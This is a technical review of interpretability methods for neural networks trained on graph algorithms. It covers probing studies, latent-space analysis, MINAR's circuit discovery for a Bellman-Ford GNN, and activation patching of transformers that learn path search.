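All three algorithms reached about 99% at the training sizes. The small gains from dropping the traces may not be real, because the means with traces combine runs with slightly different training settings, which lowered the figures for BFS and Bellman-Ford. The best runs with and without traces are nearly equal. The traces weren't necessary for learning BFS or Bellman-Ford, and they didn't solve the problems with DFS.

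DFS has longer and more complicated traces than BFS, which might explain the gap between them. To check, Saldyt and Kambhampati rewrote the BFS traces so that they visited one neighbour at a time, and cut the DFS traces down to predecessors and visited nodes. BFS still averaged 92.9% and DFS 11.7%. They suggest that training favours algorithms that can do much of their work in parallel. DFS seems to lack this property because each move depends on the one before.

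They then measured faithfulness by how accurately the network predicted the trace and how closely its attention matched the algorithm. For both BFS and Bellman-Ford, the predictions were good only in the early steps and then got worse, even though the final BFS answers were nearly always right. In the compiled Bellman-Ford network, each node attends to the neighbour that offers the shortest distance. The trained networks' attention only slightly resembled this pattern at first, and resembled it less later. Across networks, neither measure was strongly related to accuracy.

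These results are good evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness, but weaker evidence about what the networks compute, because a network may spread its attention differently from the compiled version and still pass on the right distances. Saldyt and Kambhampati also acknowledge that a BFS network might track visited nodes correctly but have trouble decoding that information into trace predictions.

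Decoders can also complicate probing by doing part of the computation. The standard graph attention network leaves edge weights out of its messages, but some CLRS decoders combine node vectors with edge features and take a maximum. The network may therefore leave part of the distance calculation to the decoder, and a probe on the node vectors would then find only a partial distance. When Saldyt and Kambhampati added edge weights to the node updates, mean accuracy on Bellman-Ford rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best run hardly improved. This is consistent with their suspicion that the decoder was doing part of the calculation, but doesn't confirm it.

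### The shape of a Bellman-Ford computation

In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) studied how all the vectors move during a run, rather than probing for a chosen quantity. They used a simplified processor, whose only non-linear operation was a maximum, trained on Bellman-Ford. At each step they combined the node vectors into one vector of 128 numbers per graph, then looked for the directions in which these vectors varied most.

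Three directions accounted for 96.4% of the variation, compared with the 2.3% expected if the vectors had been spread evenly over all 128 dimensions. Most of the variation was movement from one step to the next, so the result shows that the computation is simple in shape, but not that it follows Bellman-Ford.

A more specific test changed the input without changing the algorithm's choices. Multiplying every edge weight by a constant multiplies every distance by the same constant and changes no predecessor. The vectors for graphs that differed only in this scaling lay on a curve rather than a straight line. A linear probe for distance would therefore fit only approximately, even though the vectors varied with distance in an orderly way.

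The other change gives each node an arbitrary number q and adjusts the edge weights:

$$\hat{w}(u,v) = w(u,v) + q(u) - q(v)$$

In the four-node graph, if q is 1 for a and 0 for the other nodes, and the edges point from s towards c, the weight of s–a falls from 2 to 1 and that of a–b rises from 1 to 2. The distance of a falls to 1, those of b and c stay at 3 and 6, and Bellman-Ford makes the same choices as before. Mirjanić and colleagues found that graphs related in this way formed clearly separate clusters, so the vectors reflected the algorithm's choices as well as the numbers in the input.

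They also removed each vector's component along its cluster's main direction of variation. This lowered the network's accuracy from 93.6% to 63.5%, so the network relied on information stored there. Adding noise in the same direction lowered accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 93.2% for noise in a random direction, but accuracy varied so much between runs that this smaller difference is less convincing.

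Mirjanić and colleagues found two weaknesses. The first was a loss of resolution, meaning that the network had trouble choosing between paths of similar length. Nearly all the nodes with a wrong final predecessor had the right one at an earlier step, and only about 1% of nodes never had it. Bellman-Ford can also switch away from a correct predecessor temporarily, but it always returns to one. The researchers attributed the problem to the maximum, which sends a training signal only through the largest message, and proposed a softmax so that messages close to the largest also receive one.

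The other weakness was in handling distances outside the training range. Lowering the edge probability from 0.5 to 0.25 made paths longer, and accuracy fell from 93% to 87%. Scaling down the edge weights restored accuracy, so the size of the distances was the cause. A stronger processor, Triplet-GMPNN, handled large distances well and was over 97% accurate, so this failure is weak evidence about GNNs in general. Adding the proposed softmax to Triplet-GMPNN gave higher scores than the baseline on 15 of the 30 algorithms.

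### When a probe succeeds

Even if a linear probe recovers the 8 for node c, the network may store this estimate without using it. For example, in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), linear probes could read the carried digits at every layer of language models doing arithmetic, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not change the carries correctly. The models may represent carries in a different direction from the one they use, or the probes may have picked up something that only correlates with carrying.

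The probe may also do the computation itself. If a node's vector contained the whole edge list, a sufficiently powerful probe could run Bellman-Ford on it and output the 8, even if the network never computed it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this problem. They worked on language, where a typical probe predicts whether a word is a noun or a verb. For the control task, the researcher gives every distinct word a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs. The network has no reason to have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

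$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

On this word-class task, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes with similar accuracy.

Distances need a slightly different score. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which predicts numerical quantities such as distances, shuffles the target values at random ten times and compares the errors:

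$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{mean error on the shuffled tasks}}$$

If a Bellman-Ford probe has an average error of 0.1 on the real estimates and 0.5 on shuffled ones, the error reduction is 0.8. But shuffling destroys every pattern, so the probe has nothing to memorize that would help it on new graphs. A test closer to the original would assign each node id a random distance and use the same one in every graph. Learning these distances would show that the probe can memorize.

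Even this control can be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.5% on random word labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By the usual measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. The random labels were easy to learn because the network's vectors identify each word. Graph networks have the same problem whenever they store node ids, as the compiled Bellman-Ford network does.

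Control tasks also don't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Testing this requires changing the quantity and predicting the effect. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) does this for known intermediate values. The researchers search for the part of the hidden vector that corresponds to a value, then replace it with its counterpart from a run on another input. They compare the network's new output with the answer the true computation would give after the same replacement.

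On the four-node graph, the second input might have a weight of 2 for a–b and 10 for b–c. For this input, Bellman-Ford's estimate for b at step 2 is 4, and its final answer for c is 14. If the researcher copies the 4 into the original run after step 2, Bellman-Ford's next estimate for c is the smaller of 8 and 4 + 3, which is 7. The correct answers for the two inputs are 6 and 14, so a network that outputs 7 after its third step has almost certainly used the copied value as a distance. If it still outputs 6, the probe may have found a copy of the estimate that the network doesn't use.

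### When a probe fails

An unsuccessful probe for the 8 does not show that the network lacks an algorithm, since Dijkstra's algorithm never produces that value. Neither does Bellman-Ford if it processes the edges one at a time in a favourable order. That version has the final distances after one round, so anyone who decoded the answer that early would think the network had taken a shortcut. Researchers can do better by writing down several candidate traces and probing for the values that distinguish them. They should also try each target at every network step, because a network might be one step ahead of the trace or need two steps for each step of the trace.

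The network may also encode the right state in a form the probe can't read. The distances may lie on a curve, as in the vectors that Mirjanić and colleagues studied, or the decoder may do the last part of the calculation. An MLP probe can fit a curve, but it is also better at memorizing and so needs stricter controls. Testing the probe first on a network known to contain the state makes a later failure easier to interpret. A probe's failure on a trained network is some evidence that the distance is missing only if the same probe can find it in a compiled network, where the distance takes up a single component. Even then, the trained network may contain the distance in an encoding that is harder to read.

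### Whether training on hints makes the computation faithful

Many algorithms produce the same answers, so inputs and outputs alone may not be enough to teach a network a particular one. Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental to progress for this reason, although they noted that networks trained on hints usually depart from the algorithm in subtle ways. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) describes training on hints as restricting a network to algorithmically meaningful trajectories.

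The accuracy figures give this view little support. Mahdavi and colleagues trained three kinds of network on all 30 CLRS algorithms, with and without hints. Without hints, the average scores rose from 51.0% to 60.0%, from 52.3% to 57.0%, and from 44.7% to 49.5%. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova made a few changes to the architecture and trained a network without hints that beat the standard hint-trained one on 14 of 18 tasks.

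Hints can help more when training uses them differently. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) accept that predicting hints makes networks follow the algorithm better but has less effect on their answers. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, makes use of how often an algorithm takes the same step on different inputs. Bubble sort, for example, begins by comparing 2 and 1 whether the list is 2, 1, 3 or 2, 1, 5, 3, so Hint-ReLIC trains the network to represent that step the same way for both lists. Networks trained this way scored higher than networks without hints on 15 of 17 algorithms, and on heapsort the score rose from 68.5% to 95.2%.

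Rodionov and Prokhorenkova applied a similar idea without hints. They trained the network to treat two lists alike if their numbers had the same relative order, so it could learn any sorting method that depends only on comparisons. Their network scored 98.7% on sorting, while Hint-ReLIC scored between 92.7% and 95.2%. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) reports further gains with hints, from hiding some of them and training the network to reconstruct its input. But all these comparisons measure the accuracy of the final answer, and a network can improve its answers by following the reference algorithm less closely.

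The more direct evidence is mixed. Hints made the insertion-sort networks in the 2023 experiment somewhat more sequential, but trace predictions still decayed in the networks of Saldyt and Kambhampati, and the network of Mylonas and Spyropoulos made little use of its hints. The equation for a CLRS network may explain why, since each step receives the previous hidden vector directly as well as the predicted hints. The network can store whatever it needs in that vector and predict hints only as a side task. Even perfect hint predictions would not prove that the next step depends on them. A researcher could test this by changing a predicted hint before it goes back into the network and checking whether the later steps respond as the algorithm would.

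Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed this route in a second network for insertion sort, which reduces each node's vector after every step to a four-bit code for the node's role in the algorithm. Only these codes and the numbers being sorted go on to the next step. The network was trained on lists of 16 numbers and sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers, and every predicted code matched the reference trace.

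However, the restriction was not enough on its own. Insertion sort has to recognize when a number has reached its place and start on the next one. The network had all the information it needed for this, and training already supervised the codes and the numbers at every step. Even so, it sorted none of the lists, including those of the training length, until Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a training target that marked whether the current insertion had finished. They also gave the network the result of every comparison between neighbouring numbers. To make the network execute insertion sort faithfully, the researchers therefore had to build detailed knowledge of the algorithm into both the architecture and the training targets.

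## Searching for a shortest-path circuit whose size is known

A circuit search looks for the weights that compute the answer, whereas a probe can find a distance that the network never uses. For a graph neural network (GNN) with two message-passing layers and two-layer MLPs that computes two Bellman-Ford steps, the theorem by Nerem and colleagues leaves exactly ten non-zero parameters. MINAR is a circuit-discovery toolbox by He and colleagues, who trained such a network and tested whether MINAR would find those ten parameters. They believe this was the first use of automated circuit discovery on a GNN.

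### The network as a graph of weights

The network's MLPs have hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the first message-passing layer passes a vector of eight numbers per node to the second. The input is 0 for the source node and 1,000 for every other node, where 1,000 stands in for infinity. He and colleagues trained the network with a sparsity penalty on graphs of at most six nodes, then tested it on 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes.

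MINAR represents the network as a second graph, the computation graph, with a node for every neuron and an edge for every weight. The MLP that prepares the first layer's messages has 4,224 weights and the other three MLPs have 4,672 each, which makes 18,240 edges. Circuit searches in language models usually work at a much coarser level. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes, which gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges.

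The ten parameters form a chain with two side branches. The chain has eight edges and runs from the node's input value, through a single neuron at each stage of both layers, to the output. Each side branch is one edge that brings in the weight of the graph edge, once per layer. The theorem fixes this shape but not which neurons form the chain. There are 64 candidates at six of the stages and eight at another, so about 550 billion circuits would fit.

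### Scoring every weight at once

Activation patching would need a separate run of the network for each of the 18,240 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used to find circuits in transformers, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. MINAR's version gives the edge from neuron i to neuron j the score

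$$\text{EAP}_{(i,j)} = (z_i' - z_i)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}$$

Here z_i is the activation of neuron i on the clean input, z_i′ is its activation on the corrupted input, and ψ_j is the receiving neuron. The loss 𝓛 measures the difference between the network's predictions on the two inputs.

To corrupt a graph, He and colleagues set every edge weight to 0 and swap the starting values, so that the source gets 1,000 and all other nodes get 0. On the four-node graph, this changes the correct two-step outputs for s, a, b and c from 0, 2, 3 and 8 to all zeros. The nodes and edges stay the same, so every clean activation has a corrupted counterpart.

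The score assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is a poor assumption for a network that takes minimums. At the second step on the four-node graph, b's estimate is the smaller of 5 through s and 2 + 1 through a. Changing the weight of s–b from 5 to 1 at that step lowers b's estimate from 3 to 1. But the gradient for that weight is 0 because the path through a gave the minimum, so the predicted change is 0. Raising the weight of a–b from 1 to 10 instead increases b's estimate by 2, while the gradient predicts an increase of 9.

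EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), introduced by Hanna and colleagues, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over m inputs between the corrupted input x′ and the clean input x:

$$\text{EAP-IG}_{(i,j)} = (z_i' - z_i)^\top\, \frac{g_j(x_1) + g_j(x_2) + \dots + g_j(x_m)}{m}, \qquad x_k = x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')$$

g_j(x_k) is the same gradient as in the EAP score, computed while the network runs on the blended input x_k. With m = 5, the weight of s–b is 1.8, 2.6, 3.4, 4.2 and 5 in turn. The gradient is 1 for the first two values and 0 for the rest, so the predicted change is −4 × 0.4 = −1.6, close to the true −2. For a–b, the predicted rise is 3.6 instead of 9. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, and He and colleagues used 20. In practice the method changes all the inputs together, so even many steps do not reproduce the exact effect of patching one edge.

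The EAP formula comes from transformers, where later components receive the sum of earlier components' outputs. In MINAR's computation graph, neuron j receives z_i multiplied by a weight W_ij, so the estimated effect of patching an edge should include W_ij. The printed formula omits this weight, so it could give a high score to an edge whose weight is almost zero.

Every neuron runs once for each node of the input graph, so each edge receives many scores. MINAR averages them over the nodes, then over the graphs, and then takes the absolute value. An edge that scores +3 on one graph and −3 on another ends up with 0, even though it matters in both. Syed and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair of inputs before averaging, which prevents this cancellation.

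He and colleagues also tried two simpler scores: the weight itself and WeightGrad, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight.

### Building the circuit from complete paths

A list of the highest-scoring edges may not form a working network, because one missing edge can cut off everything before it. MINAR therefore adds complete paths. It takes the highest-scoring edge not yet in the circuit and adds the input-to-output path through it that has the largest total score. It repeats this a chosen number of times. The search is fast because the computation graph has no cycles.

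For the Bellman-Ford network, three paths are enough if the scores are right. The first could be the eight-edge chain from the node's input value. The path from each of the two edge-weight inputs then joins the chain and adds one new edge.

### The recovered circuit

EAP, EAP-IG and the plain weights all led to the predicted circuit of ten edges. He and colleagues tested it by running it without the rest of the network, then by removing it and running what was left:

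| Version of the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0578 |
| Only the ten-edge circuit | 0.0545 |
| Everything except the circuit | 21,870.7 |

The circuit is sufficient, since it does slightly better alone than the full network, and necessary, since the network fails without it. In four more training runs from different starting points, MINAR found circuits that did the same computation with different neurons.

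The size of the last number means little, because the test loss can become very large when outputs are close to zero. The loss adds up |1 − y/Φ| over the nodes within two steps of the source, where y is the true distance and Φ is the network's output, and averages the totals over graphs. An output that is too high adds at most 1 per node, so on graphs of up to 200 nodes, a loss above 20,000 must come from outputs close to zero. For example, if the true distance is 3 and the output is 0.001, that node alone adds 2,999.

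Necessity is also easy to satisfy in a chain, since removing only the last of the ten edges would eliminate the distance output as completely as removing all ten. A large circuit can easily pass the sufficiency test, because the full network always does. The result is convincing because a circuit of only ten edges passed both tests and had the predicted shape.

### Scoring a partly correct circuit

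Luck cannot explain the match. Ten edges picked at random from the 18,240 would include about 0.005 correct ones on average (10 × 10 / 18,240). Since MINAR only returns complete paths, a fairer comparison is a random circuit of the right shape. Its expected overlap is higher, about 0.07 edges, mostly because an edge from an input has only 64 possible destinations.

Researchers can score a partly correct circuit by its precision, the share of the returned edges that are in the true circuit, and its recall, the share of the true circuit's edges that the search returned. The table shows both for the four-node graph, where every weight in the true circuit is 1 and all others are 0. The last column gives the two-step outputs for a, b and c.

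| Returned circuit | Precision | Recall | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten correct edges | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2, 3, 8 |
| The ten and two unused edges | 0.83 | 1.00 | 2, 3, 8 |
| Nine edges, without the first layer's edge-weight input | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Nine edges, without the last link to the output | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two extra edges do no harm here, but one missing edge ruins the answers. Precision and recall do not reflect this difference because they count every edge equally.

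Missing edges are also the more common error on InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits. The benchmark's designers compile a program into a transformer, then train a new transformer to keep the same circuit with more natural weights (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026). *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that missed edges made up 72% of EAP's errors and 75% of EAP-IG's on this benchmark. False edges are not the more serious problem in a chain like this one, although the paper considers them so in practice, and that may be true when a person has to interpret a large circuit.

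Many circuit evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that this makes incomplete circuits look nearly faithful, because it restores edges that the search did not select. MINAR avoids the problem by keeping or removing individual weights.

Overlap with a reference circuit also does not guarantee that the returned circuit works. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG both returned circuits that shared most of their components with reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better on many tasks. The reference circuits for language models are themselves uncertain because people found them by hand. Syed and colleagues name this as a limitation of their comparison between EAP and ACDC, a slower search based on activation patching. EAP recovered the hand-found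 circuits better overall.

Syed and colleagues also found that a method can recover the right circuit even when its scores are inaccurate. On one task, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the activation patching effects they are meant to approximate. The Bellman-Ford network is small enough that researchers can check the scores directly by patching each of its 18,240 edges.

### How demanding the test was

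The success of the plain weights shows that this test was easy. The sparsity penalty pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, so the ten useful weights are the largest after training. A researcher could find the circuit by sorting the weights by size, without running the network on any graphs.

The way MINAR builds paths may also help. Each layer's update MLP receives the node's old value directly as well as the combined messages, so a path can skip the message stage. But MINAR favours the path with the largest total score, and a path through the messages has two more edges adding to its total. In this network, the correct route goes through the messages in both layers, so this scoring favours it.

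WeightGrad was the only score that failed, needing 12 edges instead of 10. He and colleagues do not explain the two extra edges, but they could be the two shortcuts that bypass the message stage. WeightGrad multiplies the sending neuron's activation by the gradient at the receiving neuron, so an edge can score highly even when its weight is zero. Both ends of each shortcut are in use, so the shortcuts could score highly without contributing anything.

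A simple change would make the test harder. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10,000 doesn't change its effect on the rest of the network. Doing this to unused neurons whose weights are small but not exactly zero would create large weights that do almost nothing. Sorting edges by weight size would then select the wrong ones. EAP's scores would not change, provided they include the factor W_ij, because the larger weight and the smaller gradient cancel out.

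### Circuits that shrink late in training

The ten-edge circuit appeared well after the network had learned to solve the task. The full network did well on the large test graphs after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The smallest sufficient circuit that He and colleagues report had 73 edges at that point, 31 after 2,000 epochs and ten by epoch 3,000. These circuits' loss hardly changed, falling from 0.0578 to 0.0565 and then 0.0545.

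He and colleagues conclude that the extra edges were a necessary part of the correct computation, rather than part of an early shortcut or memorized training examples, as in some other networks. In their account, the penalty gradually concentrated this computation in fewer neurons. The network therefore answered correctly on larger graphs before it reached its simplest form.

The ten-edge answer applies only after the pruning, because the theorem describes a network close to the minimum of its loss. If a tool returned all 73 edges at epoch 1,000, including the final ten, its precision against the final circuit would be only 14%, even though the network needed the other edges at the time. The earlier networks are less sparse and would be a more realistic test, but nobody knows their correct circuits.

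An earlier version of the experiment produced a circuit that the theorem had not predicted. The graphs had no zero-weight edges from nodes to themselves, so the minimum over the neighbours no longer included a node's own estimate. The network had to make this comparison in its update MLP, and MINAR found a circuit of 17 edges. From its weights, He and colleagues worked out that the network was using the identity

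$$\min(x_{\text{nbr}}, x_{\text{self}}) = x_{\text{nbr}} - \text{ReLU}(x_{\text{nbr}} - x_{\text{self}})$$

where x_nbr is the best distance through a neighbour and x_self is the node's own estimate. At the second step on the four-node graph, the source's best route through a neighbour has length 4 and its own estimate is 0, so the result is 4 − 4 = 0. The learned weights implement this only approximately, with 0.568 for the neighbour's value and 0.587 for the node's own. The pruning took much longer than in the other network. The circuit still had 20 edges at epoch 10,000, and the final version did not work until about epoch 18,000.

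### The reachability shortcut

For the network that learned distances and reachability together, He and colleagues added a second input, which is 1 for the source and 0 for all other nodes, and a second output. The computation graph then had 18,432 edges. The network classified the reachability of every test node correctly, to the two decimal places reported. MINAR found a circuit of 11 edges that was almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit and contained no separate breadth-first search. The reachability output was

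$$r = -0.2927\,h + 2.6463$$

where h is the activation of one neuron in the last update MLP, which represents the distance. The network answers "reachable" when r is positive. The sign changes at h = 2.6463 / 0.2927, or about 9.04.

A network can reasonably use distance to decide reachability, but this network's cut-off is a weakness because it will call a reachable node unreachable if h is above 9.04. The stand-in for infinity is 1,000, so the cut-off could be anywhere between the largest real distance and 1,000.

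To turn this into a test, a researcher has to know how h relates to distance. If h = γd, where d is the two-step distance and γ is a positive constant, the answer changes at d = 9.04/γ. The published equation does not determine γ, because the network can store a multiple of the distance and rescale it at the output. The training data suggest that γ is close to 1, since the largest distance in the training paths that the theorem requires is 4 + 5 = 9, just below the cut-off of 9.04 that γ = 1 would give. This could be a coincidence, and the training set also contained paths with random weights.

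One test works even if γ is unknown. The researcher multiplies every edge weight in a graph by the same factor and increases that factor step by step. No edge appears or disappears, so a network that runs breadth-first search should never change its answers. A network that uses the shortcut changes its answer for a node at distance d to "unreachable" when the factor passes 9.04/(γd). On the four-node graph, the two-step distances of c, b and a are 8, 3 and 2. If γ is 1, their answers change at factors of about 1.13, 3.01 and 4.52. A different γ scales all three factors equally, so the answer for c should still change first, and the answer for b should change at 8/3 times c's factor. The total edge weight stays far below 1,000, so the stand-in remains valid.

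A researcher can also test the network by marking one node as the source in the distance input and a different node in the reachability input. If the network runs breadth-first search, its reachability output should depend on the second mark. If the output depends on the first mark instead, the network is using the distance.

Both tests should use the full network. The 11-edge circuit classified only 98.3% of the test nodes correctly, so other weights contribute a little to the full network's answers. Without the circuit, accuracy fell to 82.0%, which is the share of test nodes that are reachable. This fits the equation, because without h only the positive constant remains, so the network classifies every node as reachable.

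### Seven algorithms in one network

He et al. also applied MINAR to a network with no known minimal circuit. They trained it on seven tasks from the CLRS benchmark: BFS, DFS, Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman-Ford, Prim's algorithm, finding bridges, and finding nodes whose removal splits the graph. Each task has its own encoders and decoders, but all seven share a two-layer GNN with 99,712 edges in its computation graph. The network is less sparse than the Bellman-Ford network. On graphs of 80 nodes, its accuracy was 98% for BFS, 83% for Bellman-Ford and only 36% for DFS.

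Without a reference circuit, the researchers could not calculate precision and recall. They used fidelity scores from Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, a framework for evaluating explainers. For a circuit C, the original definitions become

$$\text{fid}_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_v^{\setminus C} = \hat{y}_v\}, \qquad \text{fid}_- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_v^{C} = \hat{y}_v\}$$

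N is the number of nodes, ŷ_v is the full network's prediction for node v, and the other two predictions come from the network without the circuit and from the circuit alone. The symbol **1** equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so each score is the share of predictions that change. As with the deletion scores for explainers, a fid₊ near 1 indicates that the circuit is necessary, and a fid₋ near 0 indicates that it is sufficient. The characterization score is the harmonic mean of fid₊ and 1 − fid₋, so it is high only if the circuit is both necessary and sufficient.

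The MINAR paper prints "≠" where these formulas have "=", which reverses both fidelity scores. Suppose removing a circuit changes 90% of the predictions, and the circuit alone preserves 95%. The original formulas give a fid₊ of 0.90, a fid₋ of 0.05 and a characterization score of 0.92, while the printed ones give 0.10, 0.95 and 0.07. This is almost certainly a misprint rather than an error in the results, because the caption of the paper's fidelity plots describes a high fid₊ and a low fid₋ as good.

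On most of the seven tasks, EAP, EAP-IG and WeightGrad all found better circuits than the plain weights did, even though the plain weights had succeeded on the Bellman-Ford network. WeightGrad, the only method that failed on that network, often had the highest score. The ranking of methods on the sparse network therefore did not carry over to the denser one.

The two rankings also measure different things, recovery of a known circuit in one case and preservation of the network's predictions in the other. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far these can diverge by comparing pairs of equally large circuits in transformers and checking how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new inputs. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when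 the signals from outside the circuit came from other inputs, and in 53.4% when they were replaced with zeros.

MINAR's tests delete weights, which has the same effect as sending zeros along those edges. In the Bellman-Ford network this does little harm, because the deleted weights were already close to zero. In the seven-task network, it could change the inputs of the remaining neurons a lot. WeightGrad may therefore lead there partly because its circuits are less disrupted by zeros. Repeating the comparison with activations from other graphs in place of zeros would help to settle this.

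He and colleagues then measured how much the circuits for different tasks overlap, using weighted Jaccard similarity, which divides the total size of the weights two circuits share by the total size of the weights in either. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the edges. The circuits for Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and Bellman-Ford overlapped strongly, as did those for DFS, bridges and splitting nodes. The researchers suggest that this sharing could explain why training on related tasks together can improve performance on each.

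A high overlap can also come from the scoring method. The plain weights are the same for every task, so they would give all seven tasks the same circuit and a perfect overlap. The other scores depend on the task, but they can still favour neurons that are active on every task.

The overlap in the first group is weak evidence of shared algorithms, because all three tasks have the same kinds of input (a source, edge weights and node positions) and output a predecessor for each node. Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford even have the same correct answers, so the network could use a single method for both, which need not be either algorithm. The overlap in the second group is more informative, because DFS has a marked source and outputs predecessors, while the other two tasks have no source and classify nodes or edges. Standard algorithms for those two tasks are based on DFS. But the network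 was only 71% accurate at DFS even on the 16-node graphs used to find the circuits, so the three circuits do not share a reliable depth-first search.

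## Patching transformers trained to find paths

Unlike the Bellman-Ford network, transformers that learn to find paths usually come with no proof of what their smallest circuit must look like. Researchers can generate as many graphs as they like and check every answer, but they have to discover the algorithm themselves, with no known algorithm to check their findings against. Since 2024, five groups have tried this on similar tasks and reported different algorithms.

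### Training data without useful shortcuts

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed reconstruction. It uses directed acyclic graphs, in which every edge has a direction and no route leads back to its starting point. The input lists the edges, a start node and a goal node, and the network has to output the next node on a path to the goal.

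They measured the difficulty of a problem by its lookahead:

$$L = \min\{\, |P|,\ \max_i |S_i| \,\}$$

Here P is the path from the start to the goal, the S_i are the other routes out of the start that share no later node with P, and |·| counts edges. Suppose the path is s → a → b → c → t, and a second branch, s → x → y, ends at y. The path has four edges and the branch has two, so the lookahead is 2. After two steps along the branch, the network can rule out x, which leaves a as the answer. If the branch had four or more edges, the lookahead would be 4.

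Ordinary random graphs rarely require much search. In a sample of ten million, the lookahead was usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. A network trained on such graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, although its training data included some examples with that lookahead.

Saparov and colleagues therefore designed the balanced distribution. Each graph begins with a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, plus one or more rival branches of L or L + 1 edges. Choosing L uniformly makes long searches as common as short ones. But so far the start is the only node without an incoming edge, and every other node has exactly one. A network could exploit both facts, so the researchers attach a chain that leads into the start and add nodes with up to three parents and three children each. The added nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many edges, so the number of neighbours varies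 widely. Finally, the researchers assign random ids to hide the order in which the graph was built.

The main network had six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask, so every position could attend to every other. Its inputs had up to 41 nodes, which allows a lookahead of at most 20, because the path and one rival branch each need 20 nodes besides the start they share. After training on 883 million balanced examples with lookaheads up to 20, the network was nearly perfect on every test distribution. A second network, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, could also solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no longer ones.

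### From attention weights to a computation graph

To find out how the networks did this, Saparov and colleagues developed a five-step method that reconstructs the computation for one input at a time.

1. Run the network and record its activations, attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, take the attention weights of the final position, where the answer appears. Set each weight to 0, and separately to a large value. If either change lowers the score of the original answer by more than a threshold, mark the weight as important. The large value is necessary because a head sometimes attends strongly to every position except one, and that exception carries the information.
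3. Do the same in the earlier layers. A weight also counts as important here if changing it sufficiently alters an important weight in the last layer.
4. Find out what each important weight depends on. Replace one node's id with an unused id, or blank out the encoding of one position, and check whether the two positions still match. All earlier attention weights stay frozen, so that any change comes from the layer under study.
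5. Work forward from the input and keep track of which nodes and positions each vector contains information about. Keep an attention operation only if the vectors it connects already contain what it depends on, and if a chain of such operations leads from it to the answer.

The method patches the network directly instead of estimating effects from gradients, as attribution patching does. This takes a lot of compute, because six layers and 128 input positions give 98,304 attention weights, and the number of runs grows with the number of features tested for each weight. It was feasible only because the researchers' networks were small.

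### Path merging on a short chain

The algorithm that Saparov and colleagues expected to find is path merging. Each node's vector stores the set of nodes that can be reached from it. At every layer, a node copies the set of another node at the edge of its own set and combines the two. On the chain s → a → b → c → t, the sets grow as follows:

| After layer | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | a | b | c |
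| 1 | s, a | a, b | b, c | c, t |
| 2 | s, a, b | a, b, c | b, c, t | c, t |
| 3 | s, a, b, c, t | a, b, c, t | b, c, t | c, t |

At layer 3, s already has b in its set and copies b's set, which contains c and t, so the reach of s grows from two edges to four. To choose the next node, the network must then find the neighbour of s whose set contains t. It could equally well work backwards and store, for each node, the nodes that can reach it.

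The reach can double at every layer after the first, so six layers could cover 32 edges. It could triple in the simplified transformers of Ye and colleagues.

A merge is maximal if it combines the largest sets available at that layer. The node b can appear at several positions in the edge list, and some of those positions may hold a smaller set. If s copied only {b, c} at layer 3, it would need another layer to reach t.

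### What the reconstruction found

Saparov and colleagues analysed 2,000 inputs that the networks had not seen in training, 100 for each lookahead. They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the path from the start to the goal, an unbroken series of merges carried information about that node to the final position. Path merging explained almost all inputs in the trained networks. The method did not detect path merging in a network with random weights, so it doesn't find the algorithm in every transformer. This check is important because the method has several adjustable thresholds.

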